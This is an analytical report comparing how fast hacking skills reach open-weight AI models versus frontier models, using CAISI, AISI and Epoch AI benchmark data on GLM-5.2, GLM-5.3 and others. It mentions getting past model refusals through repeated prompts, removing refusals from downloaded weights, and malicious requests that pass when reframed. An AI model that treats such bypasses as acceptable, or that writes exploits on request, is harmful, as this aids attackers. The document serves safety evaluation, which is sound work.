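# The Spread of Narrow Dangerous AI Capabilities and What It Means for Safety Thresholds

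## What it means for a dangerous skill to spread early, and how the lag is measured

A narrow dangerous AI capability is a single hazardous skill, such as breaking into software or planning work with pathogens. It spreads when it moves from the few most capable AI models to models that many other people can obtain, and it spreads early when it reaches those models well before they match the leading ones in general ability. Much of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw in software that someone could abuse) is distinct from exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

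The frontier means the most capable models of the day. In 2026 these come mainly from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A follower developer is one whose best model trails theirs. Many followers, including the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. But being a follower and releasing open weights don't always go together. OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and the Chinese follower Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed.

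A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses these controls over any copy of the weights that others download once it publishes them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this loss as permanent, since copies circulate on private systems that can't be monitored, and people who hold the weights can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. AISI also lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and safety research that needs access to the parameters.

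Safeguards on a closed model therefore protect the public only until an equivalent without safeguards exists. Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software attacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that models of similar ability had arrived, including one with open weights and easily bypassed safeguards.

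A regulator who tracks only general ability can miss a dangerous skill that spreads faster than the rest. For example, a model might rank eighth in the world overall but second at writing exploits. A rule that covers only the top few models by general ability, or only those trained with the most computation, would not cover it.

### Two ways to count a lag

Lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level on some measure and a follower model reaching it. To measure the backward lag, an analyst takes today's best open-weight model, finds the earliest frontier model that did as well, and counts the months between their releases, which can be done immediately. The forward lag is how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best frontier model, so analysts must either forecast it or wait to measure it.

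Most published figures measure the lag by looking back. For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates a lag of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports six to seven months in cyber skill. Defenders mostly want a forward-looking measure. The two measures agree while progress is steady but differ after a sudden jump at the frontier, as these invented scores show.

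| Month | Best frontier score | Best open-weight score | Lag looking back (months) | Lag looking forward (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 120 | 110 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 150 | 120 | 3 | 9 |
| 12 | 160 | 130 | 3 | not yet known |
| 15 | 170 | 140 | 6 | not yet known |
| 18 | 180 | 150 | 9 | not yet known |

Both sides gain ten points a quarter until month 9, when the frontier gains thirty while the open-weight developers continue at ten a quarter. The backward lag stays at three months through month 12, because the open models are still passing levels that the frontier reached before or during the jump. It reaches nine months only in month 18, when an open model matches the frontier's post-jump score of 150. Nobody could have known in month 9 that the lag would be nine months. If the open-weight developers had worked out how the leader made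 its jump, they might have repeated it in month 12, and the forward lag would have been three months.

The real frontier made such a jump in April 2026. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in cyber skill, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. AISI therefore warns that its figures, which describe past progress, do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump.

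A slow frontier can also distort the lag. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that GPT-4 had a record run at the top of Epoch AI's general index. If a leader holds first place for a year and a follower matches it in the eleventh month, the follower's backward lag is eleven months, even though it is level with the frontier that day. The lag measures how old the matched achievement is, so a reader also needs to know how far the frontier has moved since.

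### The difference in lag

Whether a skill arrived early is a matter of comparing two lags. The difference in lag is a follower's lag in overall capability minus its lag in one skill:

difference in lag = overall lag − skill lag

If a developer is seven months behind overall but four months behind in exploit development, the difference is +3, so the skill arrived three months early. For a developer five months behind overall and eight months behind in the skill, the difference is −3, so the skill arrived three months late.

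Whether developers count as early or late in a skill can depend on whether the lag is counted backward or forward. Suppose the scores in the table measure exploit development, and the open-weight developers' overall lag is a steady five months in either direction. In month 9, their lag in exploit development is three months counting back and nine months counting forward. Subtracting each from the overall lag gives 5 − 3 = +2, which is early, and 5 − 9 = −4, which is late. The results differ because the frontier jumped in exploit development but not in other skills.

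The difference between two lags is also less certain than either lag alone. If each lag is accurate to within a month and a half and the errors are independent, the difference is accurate only to within about two months (√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1). A measured lead of two months could then easily be no lead at all. Using the same testers for both lags removes some of this noise, since both are measured with the same methods.

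### How testers turn many scores into one

To say that two models are equally capable, testers need to combine the results of many tests into a single number. They usually do this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. From a record of which questions each student answered correctly, it estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applies the simplest version to AI models. This version assigns each model a single ability and each task a single difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of success on the task.

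CAISI charts ability on a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Chess ratings use the same convention. With S for a model's score and D for a task's difficulty on that scale, the chance of success p is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − S)/400))

On a task of difficulty 1,000, a model scoring 1,000 has even odds, so its probability of success, p, is 50%. A model scoring 1,200 has odds of 10^0.5, or about 3.2 to 1, so p is 76%. At 1,400, the odds are 10 to 1 and p is 91%. On an easy task of difficulty 200, the weakest of these models has odds of 100 to 1 and a success rate of 99.0%, while the strongest has odds of 1,000 to 1 and a success rate of 99.9%. The same 400-point difference in ability raises the success rate by 41 percentage points on the hard task and by less than one on the easy task.

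In practice, the results are already known, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce them. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for its overall scale and fitted cyber skill separately. A model therefore has a place on two timelines, one for overall ability and one for cyber skill, and an analyst can measure a lag on each.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a closely related measure. It uses scores on whole benchmarks and gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5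 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Almost none of the benchmarks behind the general ECI test cybersecurity, so Epoch AI built a cyber version by refitting the ECI model with 34 additional cyber benchmarks, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains. Epoch also scales every domain index to rise at the same pace as the general one, so comparing the indices can't show whether cyber skill is improving faster than general ability over the long run. This scaling changes a gap measured in points but not a lag measured in months, because the lag depends only on the order in which AI models rank, which stays the same when a scale is stretched.

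Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. This limitation matters for early spread because a general index is designed to average out the unevenness across skills that would make a middling model dangerous.

### Whether skills should be expected to move together

There is good statistical reason to expect a follower's lag in hacking to differ little from its general lag. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation, to the data behind the ECI. A single component captured about half the variance, and all the weights listed for it were positive, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median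 rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If cyber skill follows the same pattern, a follower's general lag is a fair estimate of its lag in hacking.

It is less clear how widely this result applies. Benchmark scores correlate highly almost automatically when the models span many years, since a model from 2019 does worse than a model from 2025 at nearly everything. Early spread concerns models released within months of each other, which differ much less on the common factor. A set of benchmarks with almost no cyber tests also cannot show that cyber skill correlates with other skills.

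The same analysis found a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks (long jobs with tools) and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign of what Anthropic chose to work on. It contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves every skill, with a "contingent" world, in which developers fund each skill separately and happen to fund them all at the same time. Benchmark scores look much alike in both worlds. The difference would show when a developer with less money concentrated on one skill, because in the contingent world that skill would advance ahead of the rest.

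Developers have been gaining the means to improve models at particular skills. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work done after the base model is built, which includes refining models for specific tasks. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Chinese laboratories were already fine-tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks.

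Some skills benefit more from such effort than others. Reinforcement learning requires grading every attempt, and in much of cybersecurity a program can do this without an expert reviewing the results. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, the model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable software but not the patched version. Training material is also plentiful, since public records of old flaws and their repairs provide many worked problems. A scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, splits up the work and checks the results, can compensate for some of the model's weaknesses. Searching for vulnerabilities suits this approach well because many copies of the model can examine different parts of a program in parallel, and a checker can discard their mistakes.

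Where those conditions fail, a skill may arrive late. A full network attack takes dozens of dependent steps, so a model that loses track partway through gains little from doing the early steps well. AISI found open-weight models further behind on its cyber ranges, which simulate networks for such attacks, than on short tasks, though it treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. In biology, a laboratory may need days or weeks to learn whether a procedure worked, which makes automatic training on the outcome slow and expensive. Developers can also deliberately keep hazardous material out of the training data. A follower may therefore acquire some skills in a field early and others late, and even "cyber" is a broad category to describe with a single lag.

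### Where the measurements go wrong

The first problem is saturation, which affects many tests. When scores are near 0% or 100%, a benchmark hardly separates strong models from stronger ones, as the easy task in the worked example showed. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. Epoch AI rescaled the results of ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities, on the assumption that only 65% of them allow the attack the test requires. When analysts first compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, many of the benchmarks they used were close to saturated, and the two models looked more alike than they were. Newer, harder tests showed a larger difference. Saturated tests can also make a follower seem to have caught up. A hazardous skill will therefore seem to spread early if its own tests are saturated, and late if the general tests are.

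Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years were saturating within months. According to Epoch AI, as of June 2026 no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code. Claims about how far followers trail in finding vulnerabilities therefore rest on thinner evidence than claims about how far they trail in developing exploits.

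Public test sets introduce a different bias. A developer can tune a model to a well-known benchmark or let its questions slip into the training data, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do more of this tuning than others. CAISI's results for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 suggest how large the bias could be. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. If each percentage is treated as the chance of solving one typical task, the formula above puts the models about 60 points apart on the public test and about 280 apart on the private one. The two tests require different work, so this bias may not explain the whole contrast. But an analyst who measured general ability on private tests and the hazardous skill on public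 ones could find a positive difference in lag where none exists.

Testers also limit how many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each model can use. AISI allowed 2.5 million per attempt on short tasks and 100 million per run on its ranges. Comparing models at equal token budgets leaves out the advantage a cheaper model gives an attacker. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 runs with the DeepSeek model for each run with Claude.

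The number of attempts matters as much. Some results in Epoch AI's cyber index are based on a single try, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 tries succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in ten on independent tries scores 10% with a single try and 72% with twelve. An index can account for this difference if every model took a given test under the same rule, but comparing raw percentages from different companies' reports does not.

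Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. A closed model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on the task even if it could have done it, which makes the frontier look weaker and the follower look closer than they are. CAISI therefore switched off the American models' system-level safeguards when it measured their capabilities, though it left in place the refusals trained into each model. Refusals can cause the opposite error with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove them, so testing the model as published may understate what an attacker could do with it. Removing the refusals is not always necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, the testers got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts.

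## GLM-5.2: cyber skill and overall capability measured by the same testers

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It is a useful first case because CAISI (2026) measured its lag both overall and in cyber skill. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. AISI also tested the model's hacking ability in July, and other groups estimated how far open-weight models trail. The results conflict on whether cyber skill arrives earlier than overall capability.

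### A difference of two months

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore 187 days behind overall and 131 days behind in cyber skill, or in months:

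difference in lag = 6.1 − 4.3 = +1.8

The difference between the two lags is the 56 days between the releases of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, because GLM-5.2's own release date cancels out. It therefore depends entirely on whether CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to the right model on each scale. CAISI gives 95% confidence intervals for the models' scores but not for either lag. If GLM-5.2's true equal in overall ability were Opus 4.6, the difference would be zero.

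That is quite possible, because GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are hard to tell apart. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 (interval 150.9 to 161.2) and Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 (interval 152.4 to 163.1). Some of the error probably affects both models alike, so the overlap exaggerates the doubt about which is better. Still, a follower at about this level could reasonably be paired with either.

The cyber match is better supported than the overall match, since AISI also paired GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on a different set of tasks. There is some evidence against the overall match. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between those of the later Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If GLM-5.2 equals Opus 4.6 at hacking but not at ordinary programming, that fits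 the idea that its cyber skill arrived early. But CAISI's main cyber benchmarks are public, so tuning could have raised GLM-5.2's scores on them.

Comparing the cyber and overall lags may understate any cyber lead, because the overall score appears to include cyber skill. CAISI's appendix describes 15 capability tests, the same number that went into the overall score, and four of them are in cybersecurity. This overlap would bring the two lags closer together. Without the cyber tests, GLM-5.2's overall score might have matched that of an older model than GPT-5.2. On balance, CAISI's results suggest that cyber skill arrived slightly early, but they can't establish that the lead was as large as two months or rule out that there was none.

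### What the overall score hides

GLM-5.2's distance from the frontier varied greatly from one benchmark to another. CAISI reported these percentages, with their standard errors:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploit development) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no result | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
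| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
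| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

In science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 was close to the best models in the world. It scored 4.5 points below GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience, a gap of about one standard error of the difference. All five models scored at least 97% on the mathematics test, so the test does little to distinguish them. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

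ExploitBench separates the models much more clearly. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, reached 57.2%.

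GLM-5.2 appears to have been about as far from the frontier in exploit development as in difficult general programming. When the score gaps are converted to points on CAISI's ability scale, it trails Mythos Preview by about 280 points on ExploitBench and about 300 on PortBench. It trails Opus 4.8 by about 140 and 130 points, respectively. These conversions are rough because both tests give partial credit.

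GLM-5.2 is strong in science and mathematics, but it had a longer lag overall than in cyber skill, probably because easy questions provide little information about ability. In the kind of statistical model CAISI uses, the information a question provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. At GLM-5.2's success rate on OTIS-AIME, this is 0.986 × 0.014, or about 0.014. At its success rate on PortBench, it is 0.417 × 0.583, or about 0.243, nearly 18 times as much. A question that models still often get wrong therefore does more to determine the overall score than one they almost always get right.

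DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, gives a more direct sign that followers with similar general scores can differ in cyber skill. It scored within about two points of GLM-5.2 on all the science, mathematics and software tests in the table. On CTF-Archive it scored about seven points lower, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. AISI also found it weaker at hacking. A rule based on general scores alone would not detect this difference.

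The results of other firms' tests of GLM-5.2 depended heavily on the task. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that it matched leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI's ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, so GLM-5.2 could match those models at discovering vulnerabilities and still fall far behind at developing exploits. But discovery tests were close to saturation by June, which alone could explain the parity.

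Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests across a wider range of difficulty, from self-contained technical problems to multi-stage attacks and unguided searches for flaws in real systems. GLM-5.2 did best on the self-contained problems, solving three that required multi-step exploitation and a change of approach after the first attempt failed.

Anyone could use the cyber skill GLM-5.2 had. In a separate test of safeguards, CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of work without stating a malicious aim. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse because the testers used only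 prompts.

### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI ran two kinds of cyber test, and GLM-5.2's lag was longer on the one that required sustained work. The other used 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

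At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit per attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This makes it less likely that the four-month lag resulted from the particular token limit or tasks chosen.

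The long test used cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out slightly less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier even then. Results on the other ranges were broadly similar.

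GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so progress on them doesn't show how a model would fare against a well-guarded network.

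AISI did not measure overall ability, so this comparison uses CAISI's overall lag of 6.1 months. Relative to that lag, GLM-5.2 was 1.8 months early on short tasks and about 0.6 months late on the ranges. The 0.6-month difference is too small to count as a real delay, but it does not support the idea that the ability to carry out a whole attack arrived early.

Both lags were shorter than most that AISI had measured before. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, cyber skill lagged by six to ten months. Cyber skill was therefore reaching open-weight models faster in 2026. It was not necessarily spreading faster than other skills, because the overall lag could have shortened too.

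The open-weight models also cost less to run. A full run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half as much as with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI based these estimates on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. It also made no special effort to improve those models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

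Defenders still can't infer from a short lag and a low price when attacks will come. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time attackers need to find an adequate substitute for a closed model, and actual attacks. A group that can already get a strong model another way gains little from an open release, while other groups may need months to put downloaded weights to use.

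### Why Epoch AI's figures give the opposite result

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that open-weight models catch up later in cyber skill than in overall capability. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average overall lag of the best open-weight models at four months. In October, Barry and a colleague there put the cyber lag at six to seven months. Subtracting the cyber lag from the overall lag gives −2 to −3 months, about as far below zero as CAISI's result is above it.

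Much of this disagreement comes from what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest general score and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the overall lag rose from four months to six.

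The cyber estimate appears to rest on main scores alone. The leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Axios reported was specifically trained for cyber tasks. According to Epoch AI, it scored 160 on the cyber index, above March's GPT-5.4 (157) and below April's GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Applying the stricter rule to both lags gives six months overall and six to seven months for cyber, so the difference shrinks to between zero and −1 month.

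The lag also depends on the date it is counted to. CAISI's matches give the lag on the day GLM-5.2 came out, but Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3's cyber lag in mid-October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its weights two weeks later. If the lag is counted to that planned date, the same scores put it at about four to six months, close to what CAISI and AISI found for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's overall figure is an average that also includes some time after release, so the cyber figure can't simply be corrected on its own.

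More recent evidence on overall ability makes Epoch AI's result harder to dismiss. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between the best open and closed models on Epoch AI's general index at five points on 1 September, down from an average of eight in early 2026. In October the gap on the cyber index was 11 points, with the top closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scoring 171. Epoch AI scales the two indices to rise at the same pace, so the points are roughly comparable. New closed models may have widened the general gap by October, and some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests. The figures still suggest that open-weight developers had closed more of the general gap than of the cyber gap.

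The two sets of results also cover different periods of progress. CAISI and AISI matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from February, before the frontier's jump in cyber skill in April. Epoch AI's October figure is for a follower that had not yet passed the first models after the jump. Followers could have reached the February level early and still taken a long time to reach the April level.

Epoch AI's overall and cyber lags may also describe different models, because the first follows whichever open-weight model leads in general ability and the second follows whichever leads in cyber. In April, for instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the general index, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at 149.9. Defenders can compare the two leaders' lags to learn whether open-weight models as a group acquire hacking skill sooner than general skill. A regulator deciding whether to cover one model needs that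 model's own lags, which CAISI supplied for GLM-5.2.

Public benchmarks may make all of these lags look shorter than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of public and private test results, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores and make the gap look larger. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. Either problem could raise or lower the measured cyber lag relative to the general lag, depending on which tests it affects more.

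Even if open-weight models gain cyber skills late, that alone would not make cyber unusual. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The lag for this harmless visual skill was about the same as for hacking. Epoch AI's general index may show a shorter lag than many of the individual skills people care about.

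### Time horizons and a December estimate

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured cyber skill with a method from the evaluator METR. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models had a horizon of about three hours, and open models trailed by about 5.7 months. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* identifies the open model in this comparison as GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026.

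A ratio of time horizons converts into a lag if the frontier's horizon doubles at a steady rate:

lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier horizon / follower horizon)

Mozilla used METR's general results in this way. It found that the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times the open models' and doubled every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber skill since 2024, and its lag for GLM-5 was also 5.7 months. By the formula, a lag of one doubling time would mean that GLM-5 could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, half as long as the frontier models could handle.

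Such estimates are sensitive to the token budget. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Without a larger budget, an increase of that size would take about ten months at Lyptus's doubling rate. If GLM-5 gained less than its rivals from a larger budget, its lag could be much longer than 5.7 months.

GLM-5's cyber skill was early or late depending on which overall lag it is compared with. Compared with Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for open models in general, it was about a month late. But GLM-5 was not the best open-weight model at the time. It scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's general index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier, in April 2025. Compared with that ten-month lag, its cyber skill was about four months early. If Epoch AI's wide intervals allow a tie with GPT-5, released in August 2025, GLM-5's overall lag falls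 to about six months and its cyber skill was barely early.

The latest overall estimate is shorter than any of these. Raschka measures the backward lag on the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

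This figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability, while Epoch AI's October cyber lag is for the hacking skill of GLM-5.3, an older model from another company. Subtracting the cyber lag from this figure would give −3 to −4 months, but that would not compare the two abilities in the same model.

In the table below, the CAISI lags come from the release dates of the matched models, and Raschka's days are converted to months.

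| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | Overall: general ECI | 3 (average) |
| AISI | 2025, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | 2026 | GLM-5 | Cyber: time horizon | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available, January to May 2026 | Overall: general ECI | 4 (average); 6 by the stricter rule |
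| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall: 15 benchmarks | 6.1 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber: separate scale | 4.3 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber: short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber: ranges | Just under 7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber: short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber: ranges | More than 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open models in general | Overall: time horizon | 4.4 |
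| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | Visual reasoning: furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber: cyber ECI | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall: Progress Index | 3.1 (2.1 at release) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Overall: Progress Index | 5.8 |

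## GLM-5.3: a follower model trained on vulnerability discovery

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists scores for both models, and comparing them is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a follower can raise one hazardous skill ahead of the rest. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the cybersecurity training, because Z.ai expanded training in coding and long agentic tasks at the same time and the card has no scores for a version trained without the cyber tasks.

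### What Z.ai changed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to better scores more likely. Suppose a model finds a planted flaw in 5% of its attempts, and each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. Many methods subtract the average reward, here 0.05, from each attempt's reward, so a success counts as +0.95 and a failure as −0.05. One success therefore shifts the model 19 times as strongly as one failure.

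If the model always fails or always succeeds at a task, every attempt gets the average score and the model learns nothing from it. The method works best on skills the model already shows some of the time, as GLM-5.2 did in hacking. Which skills improve depends on which tasks the developer supplies and whether a program can grade them.

Z.ai supplied many more tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), it needed more environments (simulated workspaces with a task to complete) than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.ai also split the records of very long attempts into compacted segments so the model could learn from long jobs as well as short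 ones.

Z.ai deliberately added training data and environments that rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding vulnerabilities, as DeepLearning.AI and Axios reported. The company describes the model's cyber skill as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but "emergent" is misleading for vulnerability discovery because the company trained the model to do it.

The gain in exploit development is harder to explain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the size of the gain unintended, but also attributes it to rewards available for exploiting vulnerabilities. If some training tasks rewarded working exploits, the gain is an ordinary result of training. Otherwise, practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them, and a developer who only wanted a bug-finder for defenders could unknowingly produce a model that writes exploits. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data,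 so outsiders can't tell which happened.

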